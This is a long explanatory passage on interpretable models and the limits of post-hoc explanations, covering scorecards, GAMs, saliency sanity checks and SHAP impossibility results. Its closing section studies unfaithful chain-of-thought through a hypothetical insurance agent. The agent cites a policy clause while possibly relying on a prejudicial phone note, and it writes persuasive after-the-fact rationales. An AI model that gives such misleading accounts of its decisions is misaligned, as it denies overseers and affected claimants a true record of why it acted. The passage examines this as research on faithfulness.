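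A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the reader works through from the top. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20. Failing that, it predicts an arrest if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three at any age. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. CORELS, the program that produced this list, minimises:

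share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. CORELS can prove that no other rule list gets a lower total, but the proof only covers the training data and the chosen λ. A shallow decision tree is similar to a rule list, except that each answer determines the next question.

A generalised additive model, or GAM, can show finer detail. It has a separate curve for each input, and it adds up one number from each curve:

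log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here p is the predicted risk, f₁ is the curve for the first input x₁, and β₀ is a starting value. The left-hand side is the log odds, a scale on which adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) treats scorecards as a special case of this formula.

Some effects depend on two inputs together, like the extra risk for applicants with both a low income and a missed payment in the two-input model. A GAM with pairwise terms, called a GA2M, has a separate small table for such a pair, so people can read the joint effect directly, while SHAP has to split it between the two inputs.

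An explainable boosting machine is a GAM or GA2M made of many small decision trees, each of which uses only one input or one pair of inputs. The fictional bank's 400 trees mix all five inputs. If each tree used only one input, the bank could add up the trees for each input, such as income, into a single curve, and a reviewer would read five curves instead of 400 trees.

### Reading and changing a curve

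Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, built a GA2M that predicts which pneumonia patients will die. Its age curve stays at −0.27 until age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. The model's starting value of about −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%. If a patient's other terms cancel out, being 40 lowers the risk to about 8%, and being 86 raises it to about 14%.

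A reviewer also looks for odd shapes. This curve jumps at 67 and 86 and dips after 100. Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 100 resamples of the data and drew the spread of the results as error bars. The bars are wide above 90, where there are few patients, so the dip is probably noise. The jump at 67 may be real, and the researchers suggest that retirement changed people's health insurance or activity. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana warned that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human behaviour or policy.

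If a curve is wrong, the reviewer can redraw or delete it. Caruana and colleagues centre every curve on zero, so deleting one does not raise or lower the predictions overall.

The reviewer can also force a curve to be monotonic, so that it never changes direction. Suppose the bank's income curve has the values +0.30, +0.10, +0.20 and −0.20 for four income bands with equal numbers of applicants. Because of the rise from +0.10 to +0.20, a better-paid applicant can get a worse score. Replacing both values with their average, +0.15, removes the rise. If income appears in no pairwise term, the curve then proves that a higher income never worsens an applicant's score. The model may fit past loans slightly less well, because the rise may have been real.

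All this assumes that people can make sense of the curves. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that explainable boosting machines often produce shapes so irregular that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. Koike restricted each pairwise term to a single smooth bump, and the resulting model still matched standard GAMs on six datasets. Length can also be a problem. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for hospital readmissions, with more than 4,000 terms, which nobody is likely to read in full. They explained its predictions for three patients by showing the top six terms for each.

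### The asthma error

The pneumonia data came from a mid-1990s project whose goal was to treat low-risk patients at home and admit the rest to hospital. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to one who survived, so random guessing scores 0.5.

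Another program in the project produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But if doctors had used the model to decide who could go home, they might have sent home asthmatic patients who needed that care.

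The team knew ways to fix the asthma effect in the neural network, but rejected the network because they could not tell what similar problems it might contain. For example, pregnant women might also have received more intensive care and so have looked safe to send home. The team instead used logistic regression, in which the asthma effect was a single negative weight that anyone could change.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their GA2M on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. Asthma again seemed to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects that were not found in the original study. This time the readable model was slightly more accurate, with an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression.

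Reading the model showed only the direction of each effect. A reviewer with no medical training would see that asthma lowers the score and cancer raises it, and would have no reason to object to either. Only someone who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and that hospitals treat asthmatic patients differently could recognise the error. Testing would not have caught it, because the test patients had received the same care. Deciding how high the corrected value should be also takes medical judgement, because the data contain little information about how asthmatic patients fare without intensive care.

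Caruana considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers, presumably because insurers want to predict what happens to patients under the care they actually get.

### Rudin's argument and the reply

Rudin argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. A perfectly accurate explanation would be the same as the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin also argues that organisations gain little from using unreadable models, because simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful inputs. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest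 in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well as the black boxes, and one of them won a prize.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. On data from a Florida county, COMPAS was no more accurate than the short rule list above. This is an argument for fewer inputs rather than for readability, since even the bank's unreadable model has only five. Rudin thinks the COMPAS formula may be simple enough to read, but the owner keeps it secret. A bank that buys a scorecard therefore has to make sure it can see the points.

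There is also a theoretical reason to expect that accurate simple models exist. Many different models usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well, and Rudin suspects that when there are very many, at least one is likely to be simple. This conjecture does not guarantee that any particular dataset has such a model.

Critics reply that readable models can be less accurate, as in the 1990s, when logistic regression scored 0.77 against the network's 0.86. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), GAMs lose accuracy where the outcome depends on many inputs acting together, though they remain competitive on small tables of data. In a critical application, less accurate predictions can mean more missed illnesses or more wrongly refused loans.

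An organisation can largely answer this question by measuring how accurate readable models are on its task. Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report this accuracy. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) similarly recommends starting with a simple model and checking how much accuracy each increase in complexity adds.

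### Accuracy on recent benchmarks

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 types of model on 51 datasets. They rate the models with Elo scores, as in chess. After tuning, LightGBM, a program that builds boosted trees like the bank's, scores 1450, the explainable boosting machine 1236 and a linear model 882. These scores imply that LightGBM would beat the explainable boosting machine on about 77% of datasets. But Elo only measures how often a model wins, and the margins vary enormously:

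| Task and measure | Linear model | Explainable boosting machine | LightGBM | Best untuned foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit (AUC, higher is better) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Consumer credit (AUC) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| Credit card default (AUC) | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Maternal health risk (log loss, lower is better) | 0.795 | 0.562 | 0.462 | 0.405 |
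| Aerofoil noise (typical error, lower is better) | 4.750 | 1.955 | 1.480 | 1.119 |
| Protein structure (typical error) | 5.188 | 4.234 | 3.381 | 2.912 |

The last column is for tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks already trained on many other tables, often artificial ones. The user supplies past cases along with a new one, and the network predicts its outcome without further training. Nobody can read such a model, and every past case supplied becomes part of the calculation.

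On the credit tasks, Rudin's claim holds up well. Out of 1,000 pairs of one good and one bad borrower from the consumer credit data, the explainable boosting machine would rank 865 correctly and LightGBM 866. The simpler linear model does clearly worse on two of the three credit tasks, so a bank may need curves rather than a plain weighted sum. The critics are right about the last three rows, one of which is medical. The explainable boosting machine's typical error on aerofoil noise is 32% higher than LightGBM's and 75% higher than the foundation model's.

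In other benchmarks, how well a readable model performs depends on the dataset and on which readable model an organisation picks. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression scores 0.701 and XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, scores 0.716. On another, logistic regression scores 0.358, a single decision tree 0.932 and XGBoost 0.974. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting amounts, but no method was reliably best at sorting cases into classes.

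Foundation models don't win everywhere either. In *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 142 datasets, they do well with up to 100,000 training rows but lose to tuned traditional methods on larger datasets and on data that come in groups. They have kept improving during 2026, so the gaps in the last three rows of the table may now be wider. TabArena also leaves out distribution shift, so the bank has little reason to count on a lead of 0.005 if next year's applicants differ from past ones.

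For the fictional bank, these results favour a model with five curves over one with 400 trees, provided that a trial on its own loans shows a similarly small gap in accuracy. A hospital with data like the maternal health set would have to weigh readability against accuracy.

### Images, text and open-ended tasks

Tables suit readable models because each column means the same thing in every row. The same pixel can show different things in different scans, since a tumour can appear anywhere, so a curve for the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing. Rudin accepts that short lists of inputs make no sense for images.

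Rudin's alternative is a network that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, for instance, it matches the head, throat and feathers to stored examples and adds up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. The comparisons are part of the calculation, unlike a heatmap that another program adds later. But a neural network still computes the similarity, so a radiologist could see which two patches it matched without knowing whether the match was based on the tumour's edge or the scanner's contrast setting.

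Free text is difficult for a directly readable model because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. A model that gave "cancer" a fixed number of points would add them for "no sign of cancer" too. A hospital could have a language model extract facts from clinical notes and feed them into a scorecard, but reading the scorecard would not show whether the facts were right.

An open-ended task may have no fixed list of inputs or outputs. For example, an agent that tidies a customer database can choose among too many sequences of actions for a scorecard to list in advance.

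### What a readable model can still get wrong

Reading a model can uncover problems in its data. The pneumonia model's curve for heart rate looked strange because 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0. The hospitals had apparently entered 0 when a patient's pulse was normal or had not been measured. A reviewer could spot this only because it affected so many records. A single misfiled late payment would not visibly change the bank's curves.

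Curves also don't show what causes what. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing one input can change the curves for inputs correlated with it. *FlagGAM* (2026) presents a method for learning readable rules, but cautions that such rules may reflect bias or faulty measurement, and that users should not treat them as causal thresholds unless experts in the field have checked them.

A readable model can also be unfair. The first line of Rudin's rule list treats young men differently from young women. Anyone can see this, which is an advantage over COMPAS, but someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable. Other unfairness is harder to see. The list does not include race, but Rudin notes that age and criminal history are correlated with race in all the recidivism data the team used. A reviewer would have to compare error rates between groups, and the rules do not contain those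 rates.

Finally, a readable model's reasons are rarely the only ones available. The Rashomon set is all the models of a given type whose error is within a small margin of a good reference model's (*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, 2026). Two models in the set can classify the same person differently. If each misclassifies 10% of people, with no overlap, they disagree about 20%.

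Two models can produce the same refusal from different factors, such as late payments in one and the size of the loan in the other. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity. Rudin's conjecture also relies on there being many good models, which Rudin welcomes because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. Software can now list the whole set of good models for decision trees and GAMs, according to *VAR* (2025), and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes searches for less discriminatory models within such a set. But an applicant whom the bank refuses for late payments may never learn that an equally accurate scorecard would have approved her.

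## How accurately do explanations describe the model?

The points in a scorecard are the model's actual calculation, but a post-hoc explanation can look sensible and still describe the model wrongly. Experiments published in 2018 and 2022 raised doubts about several popular explanation methods, and researchers have since proved limits on what such explanations can establish.

### Heatmaps of a network that has learned nothing

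If a heatmap depends on what a network has learned, then destroying what it has learned should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) with random ones, layer by layer, from the output back towards the image. After each step they redrew the heatmap and compared it with the original.

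The other test compared the heatmaps of two networks, one trained on correctly labelled images and the other on the same images with their labels shuffled. The second network memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than guessing on new images. For example, if a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heatmaps as one trained on the true diagnoses, those heatmaps could not explain anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

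Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps did not change even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, the combination Selvaraju and colleagues had proposed for bringing out details such as a cat's stripes, also failed. An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a network, produced strikingly similar pictures.

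With integrated gradients, the outline of a junco, a small bird, was still visible in the heatmap after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network. The ranking of pixels also stayed similar when they ignored the plus and minus signs, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Because the pixel values are part of the formula, the shapes in the image appear in the heatmap whatever the slopes are. Someone who judges the heatmap by eye would probably not notice that the network had changed.

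These tests can show that a method is unsuitable, but passing them doesn't prove that a heatmap is right. The results also depend on the task, according to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). Its experiments used images of two objects, such as a shape and a digit, with one network trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network, and its maps for a random network looked different, so it passed this time. In a photograph of a single bird, the right thing to highlight may be its outline, so it is hard to tell a good method from an edge detector.

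A hospital could repeat the weight test on its own scans using a copy of the network with scrambled weights. To make that copy, it would need access to the original weights, which it may not have if it bought finished software.

### Two methods, two answers

Data scientists often check an explanation by computing another one. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, of whom 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the result. They did not expect the numbers to match, because LIME and SHAP use different scales. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against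 it in another.

Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement between six methods on four datasets. "Feature agreement" is the share of the top inputs that two explanations have in common, and "rank agreement" is the share that they also list in the same position. If two explanations of the bank's model both list late payments, income and loan size as the top three inputs but swap the first two, their feature agreement is 100% and their rank agreement is 33%.

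On data about criminal defendants, which has seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 inputs. For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. For images, agreement depended on the size of the pieces being ranked. LIME and SHAP ranked large regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.001 when integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, ranked single pixels.

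Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half of them from industry, and asked which they would rely on. When a disagreement involved SHAP, people chose SHAP about two-thirds of the time. In a third of the answers, people cited the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and in another third they said the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is worrying, because a model that has learned a strange shortcut should have a strange explanation, and someone who rejects that explanation loses the evidence of the fault.

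Fourteen of the participants had encountered conflicting explanations in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm, and five had no way to resolve the conflicts. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

However, two conflicting explanations can both be correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that methods commonly disagree because they compute different quantities. Consider the applicant with a low income and a missed payment in the two-input model from earlier. If everyone in the comparison group has a low income, SHAP attributes the difference in risk entirely to the missed payment. If everyone in the group has missed a payment and half have a low income, the applicant's risk is 0.15 above the group's average of 0.45, and SHAP attributes all of that difference to income. Both calculations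 are exact. Before choosing which explanation to believe, people should therefore check that both methods explain the same output, divide the case into the same features and use the same comparison group.

Agreement between explanation methods is not strong evidence of accuracy either. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that two methods can agree when neither is faithful to the model. For instance, LIME and SHAP can both run a model on combinations of inputs that no real applicant has, so odd model behaviour on those inputs could distort both explanations in the same way.

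Explanation methods still disagree in newer software. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model with 17 inputs and found that eight of the ten highest-ranked inputs were the same. But the input LIME ranked first, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

Data preparation can also change an explanation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, grouped one input, age, into bands and otherwise kept the classifier the same. Depending on the conditions, 45% to 94% of cases had a large change in their SHAP values although the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed. A bank that sees this year's SHAP values drift from last year's should therefore check whether someone has changed the bands before concluding that its applicants have changed.

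A supplier of explanations can also manipulate them, as Günther and colleagues note, so an organisation should not rely only on the supplier's own checks.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues, in a paper revised on 30 November 2026, address the more basic question of how much anyone can learn from an explanation beyond what the prediction already tells them. The applicant starts with every model the bank might be using, such as every possible decision tree. She rules out the models that would not have given her a score of 14%, then uses the explanation to rule out any remaining models that would have produced a different one. They call the explanation informative if this last step narrows down how the model could treat other people.

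More exactly, the definition uses two lists for n other applicants drawn at random. The first contains every set of predictions for them that is possible given her score, and the second contains every set that is possible given both her score and the explanation. The explanation is informative for n applicants if there is some chance that the second list is shorter. Otherwise, it is uninformative.

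An explanation meets this low standard if it rules out even one pattern of predictions in a tiny region around the applicant. A faithful explanation can still fail to meet it. For example, an explanation that only repeats the score of 14% is perfectly faithful but rules out nothing.

Gradients show why a real explanation can fail as well. Suppose the risk depends smoothly on monthly income x, in thousands of euros, and consider two models:

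f(x) = 0.14 − 0.05(x − 2.6)

g(x) = 0.14 − 0.05(x − 2.6) + 0.10(x − 2.6)²

At the applicant's income of €2,600, both models estimate her risk at 14% with a slope of −0.05, so the explanation is the same for both: a slightly higher income would slightly lower her risk. If she earned €3,600, model f would estimate her risk at 9% and the bank would lend to her. Under model g, her estimated risk would fall until her income reached €2,850, then rise to 19% at €3,600. She cannot tell from the explanation which model the bank uses.

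She could tell if she also knew how quickly the model's slope can change. If it can change by at most β per thousand euros, then d thousand euros from her income, the risk is within βd²/2 of the straight-line forecast. With β = 0.02, her risk at €3,600 would be between 8% and 10%, so she would get the loan. This limit rules out model g, whose slope changes by 0.2 per thousand euros. A limit on the slope alone would not help, because even a gentle slope can reverse within a few cents of her income.

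Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for four types of explanation:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Smooth models, even with a limit on the slope | Models with limits on both slope and curvature |
| SHAP | Trees of unlimited depth, and sums of one-input curves made from such trees | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor that allows exceptions | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
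| Anchor with no exceptions | | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | Trees of unlimited depth, and continuous or smooth models | Trees of limited depth |
| Strictly closest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth, and continuous or smooth models |

An anchor with no exceptions and a strictly closest counterfactual do better because each describes a whole region. Everyone who satisfies the anchor gets the same result, and every case closer to the applicant than the counterfactual gets the applicant's result. In practice, software rarely produces either, because it checks only a sample of the cases an anchor covers and searches only approximately for the closest counterfactual.

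Günther and colleagues prove that where one explanation is uninformative, any finite number of explanations is too (for anchors, provided the rules do not overlap). This is a problem for validators who average thousands of SHAP values to get a picture of the whole model.

The result for sums of one-input curves may be surprising, since SHAP works so well on them. For a model with five separate curves, SHAP correctly recovers the height of each curve at the applicant's values, relative to the average. But this is only one point on each curve, and the theorem assumes that inputs vary continuously, so nobody else has exactly her income. Some of the bank's inputs don't vary continuously. Everyone with two late payments would get the same attribution for them, so she would learn something about those people. A bank with such a model could also show her the curves instead.

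A limit on depth can also be too high to be useful. If each of the bank's 400 trees has at most three questions in a row, merging them gives a single tree at most 1,200 questions deep. This depth is limited, so SHAP is informative in the formal sense. But the proof uses a sample with more applicants than the tree can have endpoints. That could mean over 2^1200 applicants, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A smaller sample may be enough, but the theorem does not establish how small.

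These results concern what a person can conclude with certainty. Banks don't use arbitrary trees, so a conclusion that might be false for some conceivable model could still be true for most real ones. Günther and colleagues cover only tabular data and leave conclusions that are only probably right to future research. They recommend telling people how simple or stable the model is along with each explanation, which vendors would first have to measure.

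### Which way would the score move?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the attribution methods SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing for two practical uses. One is telling an applicant whether a higher income would raise or lower her risk score, and the other is telling a hospital whether its network responds to a watermark on an X-ray.

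The proof covers any attribution method that is "complete" and "linear". Completeness means that the attributions and the average output add up to the model's output, which is the first property on Lundberg and Lee's list. When a model is a sum of functions that each take one input, a linear method gives each input the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which vendors and researchers usually count as strengths.

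In a model whose only input is income, the SHAP value of income is the applicant's score minus the group's average. Suppose an applicant's predicted risk is 14%, the average is 10%, and her risk would fall if she earned a little more. Income then has a SHAP value of +0.04. Now suppose the model changes only for people whose incomes are far from hers, and the average rises to 18%. The SHAP value becomes −0.04, although the predictions for her and people with similar incomes are the same as before. Income could also have a SHAP value of +0.04 in a model where earning a little more would raise her risk. The SHAP value therefore doesn't show whether earning a little more would raise or lower her score.

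Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general version. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, a flexible enough class of models contains one that has both. Suppose someone uses a rule to turn attributions into yes-or-no answers. Let its sensitivity be the chance of a "yes" when "yes" is correct, and its specificity the chance of a "no" when "no" is correct, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Then:

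sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, so it already reaches the maximum.

The theorem requires inputs that can take more than a few values, a baseline that includes cases outside the applicant's neighbourhood, and flexible models, such as neural networks. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which SHAP works. But Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a very simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a random value of a, and proved that under certain conditions the sign of the attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time.

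They also tested ordinary trained networks that weren't designed to produce misleading attributions. They used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and picked 20 cases, then moved one input at a time up and down by 10% of its range to see how the network responded. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. No method clearly beat guessing on images, although the test treated each pixel as a separate input, and radiologists don't read heatmaps that way.

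Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient correctly shows whether a model responds to an input if the change in that input is small enough. This is compatible with Günther and colleagues' finding that gradients are uninformative, because they are interested in predictions for other applicants. The change may have to be smaller than the difference between any two real applicants.

SHAP only divides up the difference between one score and an average, so a defender could fairly object that it was never meant for these uses. But people do use it this way. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

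Their own suggestion is to test the model directly. To find out whether it responds to an input, change that input at random n times and see whether the output moves. If the output can change by at most L per unit of input, the chance of detecting an effect of size ε within a distance δ is:

1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ (L × δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough for a 92% chance, and the test never gives a false positive. The number of runs needed grows very quickly when inputs can act together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a chance of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark.

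This formula does not apply to the bank's trees, because their output jumps and no value of L exists. But the jumps make an exact answer possible. A tree with at most three questions in a row contains at most seven questions, so the 400 trees have at most 2,800 cut-off points. If the applicant's other inputs stay the same, her score can change only where her income crosses one of these points. The software firm can run the model once in each gap between them and learn exactly how her score depends on her income. This is as good as a proof for this one applicant and this one input, and it needs no attribution method.

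### How long would a complete explanation be?

Rudin argued that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, and *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves a version of this. It measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Any explanation with a shorter program must then differ from the model for some input. The proof does not show how often the two differ, or whether those inputs occur in practice.

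Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, relate the length of an explanation to the difficulty of the task and to how well the AI does it. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate, as precisely as anyone likes, the probability of every output the AI might give. For an input x and a correct output y, they prove:

−log Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

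Q(y|x) is the probability that the AI gives to the correct output, so the first term is small when the AI performs well. The explanation is ℓ bits long. On the right, C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that turns the input into the correct output, and the constant c is the same for every AI and every input. The inequality also holds on average over all inputs.

The idea behind it comes from data compression. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the AI's probabilities for an input x and use them to encode the correct output y, with shorter codes for likelier outputs. The code for y takes about −log Q(y|x) bits, where Q(y|x) is the probability the AI gives to y. The explanation and the code together are enough to produce y from x, so their combined length cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that does so.

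For example, suppose the shortest recipe for a correct output takes a million bits, and a good AI reduces the code to 200,000. The explanation must supply roughly the other 800,000 bits. That is about 114,000 characters of plain English, or nearly two hours of reading for a single output.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex task, good performance, an explanation short enough for people to understand, and complete faithfulness. They would give up complete faithfulness, and they want AI governance to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

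But the inequality requires little of an explanation when outputs are short. A recipe can contain the answer itself, so C(y|x) is never much more than the length of y. The bank's model predicts whether someone will default, which takes one bit to write down, and the unknown constant c could easily be larger than that. "14%" is a completely faithful explanation of the applicant's result in this sense, because it fixes the probability of both outcomes. If a language model writes a 1,000-character summary of a patient's notes, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the summary. It could matter more for images and long documents, but Suzuki and Wang accept that calculating the complexity of such tasks is practically impossible.

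A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up 56 billion bits if each parameter uses eight. Someone who read English text day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the parameters would take 14 years. The parameters are a completely faithful description of the model, but too long for anyone to use. A shorter one may exist, but nobody has it.

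Few organisations need a description of everything a model does. The bank may need to know that a higher income never counts against an applicant, which the firm can prove from the way it built the trees. A hospital may need to know whether its network responds to marks left by a particular scanner. None of these theorems rules out a completely true statement about one property, even if it leaves out almost everything else about the model.

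### Finding bugs

Günther and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for debugging and for exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. An explanation may also expose a fault that ordinary testing would miss, because test data often contain the same accidental patterns as the training data. A model that relies on such a pattern scores well until it is used where the pattern is absent. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that audits using explanation methods have repeatedly found hidden faults in accurate models.

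*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) tested an explanation method that scores each moment of a recording by its importance to the model's result. The researchers added coughs to speech recordings and trained a model on them to recognise the speaker's emotion, so that it learned to rely on the coughs. The method's scores located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, where guessing scores 0.5. For a model trained on the original recordings, the explanation of one happy clip highlighted the word "great".

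The explanation also gave the cough in that clip some importance for the model trained on clean recordings, perhaps because its training data contained few coughs. A highlighted cough is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of a fault. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, includes this kind of follow-up. It first looks for words or other attributes that are unusually common with one label, then tests whether the classifier relies on them. An engineer can also test what LIME reports. LIME suggested that the classifier Ribeiro and colleagues examined relied on the word "Posting". The engineer can delete that word from the posts and run the classifier again. If the answers change, the finding no longer depends on LIME being right.

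When a search finds nothing, no such check is possible. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting accidental patterns as a significant challenge for current methods. Sparse autoencoders, which try to split a network's internal activity into separate features, often fail on data that differ from the training data. The audio researchers also knew what to look for because they had added the coughs themselves, an advantage a hospital would not have. A radiologist looking through heatmaps doesn't know whether to watch for a clip, a watermark or the edge of the scanner bed, and may not recognise the fault even when the heatmap highlights it.

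## Do a language model's stated reasons show how it decided?

A radiologist has to interpret the coloured patch on a heatmap, whereas a language model can state its reasons in ordinary sentences. Those sentences can be convincing even when they have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

Suppose an insurer gives a language-model agent access to its policies, claim files and email. A warehouse worker hurts his back and claims on his income-protection policy. The agent opens the policy, a letter from his doctor and the notes of two phone calls, then rejects the claim. Its email to him cites clause 7, which excludes recently treated conditions. In one of the phone notes, a call-centre employee had written "third claim this year, sounded evasive". When the worker complains, the claims manager has to find out whether that note influenced the rejection.

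### Five records of one decision

The insurer's software might give the manager any of these:

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale written after the answer | New text that supports the rejection | Any record of what happened before the answer |
| Reasoning trace | The text the model wrote while working towards the answer | Anything that influenced the answer without appearing in the text |
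| Provider's summary of the trace | A shorter version of that text | Whatever the summary dropped, which could include the phone note |
| Citations | Pointers to clause 7 and the doctor's letter | Whether those documents changed the decision, and what else the agent read |
| Action log | Files opened, records changed and emails sent, with times | Why the agent did any of it |

If the manager asks the agent afterwards why it rejected the claim, the model writes a new rationale that fits the conversation so far, and an exclusion clause makes that easy. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) produces such rationales on purpose, by giving a model the answer and asking for "convincing step-by-step reasoning that leads to this answer". The tone of a rationale doesn't help the manager judge it. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) notes that people admit when they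 don't know something, while current AI systems write almost equally fluently whether or not they have a sound basis.

A reasoning trace is better evidence because the model generates it before the answer and uses it as input for what follows, so the trace can affect the result, though it may not. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that models often keep generating text long after their answer is fixed. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) tested eight models on 200 factual questions and compared the reasoning they wrote for opposite answers to the same question. With the framing phrases removed, these texts were 96% as similar as texts written for the same answer. If the agent would have written nearly the same text before approving the claim, the manager learns little from it about what determined the decision.

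Some providers show customers only a summary of the trace, which can leave out the one sentence that mattered. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* similarly found that, in models with both internal thinking text and reasoning meant for users, the reasoning meant for users varied less with the decision than the internal text did. The manager should therefore find out which text she is reading.

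### A hint that changes the answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt to the trace and from the trace to the answer, with no shortcut around the trace. It measures this with three properties:

- **Sufficiency:** the trace makes the answer easier to predict.
- **Completeness:** the trace captures everything in the prompt that affects the answer.
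- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

Suppose the agent's trace covers only clause 7 and the doctor's letter. The trace is sufficient, because anyone who reads it will expect a rejection. It is incomplete if the phone note also influenced the decision. To test whether the trace is necessary, someone could change its finding to no earlier treatment, then let the model continue. If the model still rejects the claim, its decision did not depend on that part of the trace.

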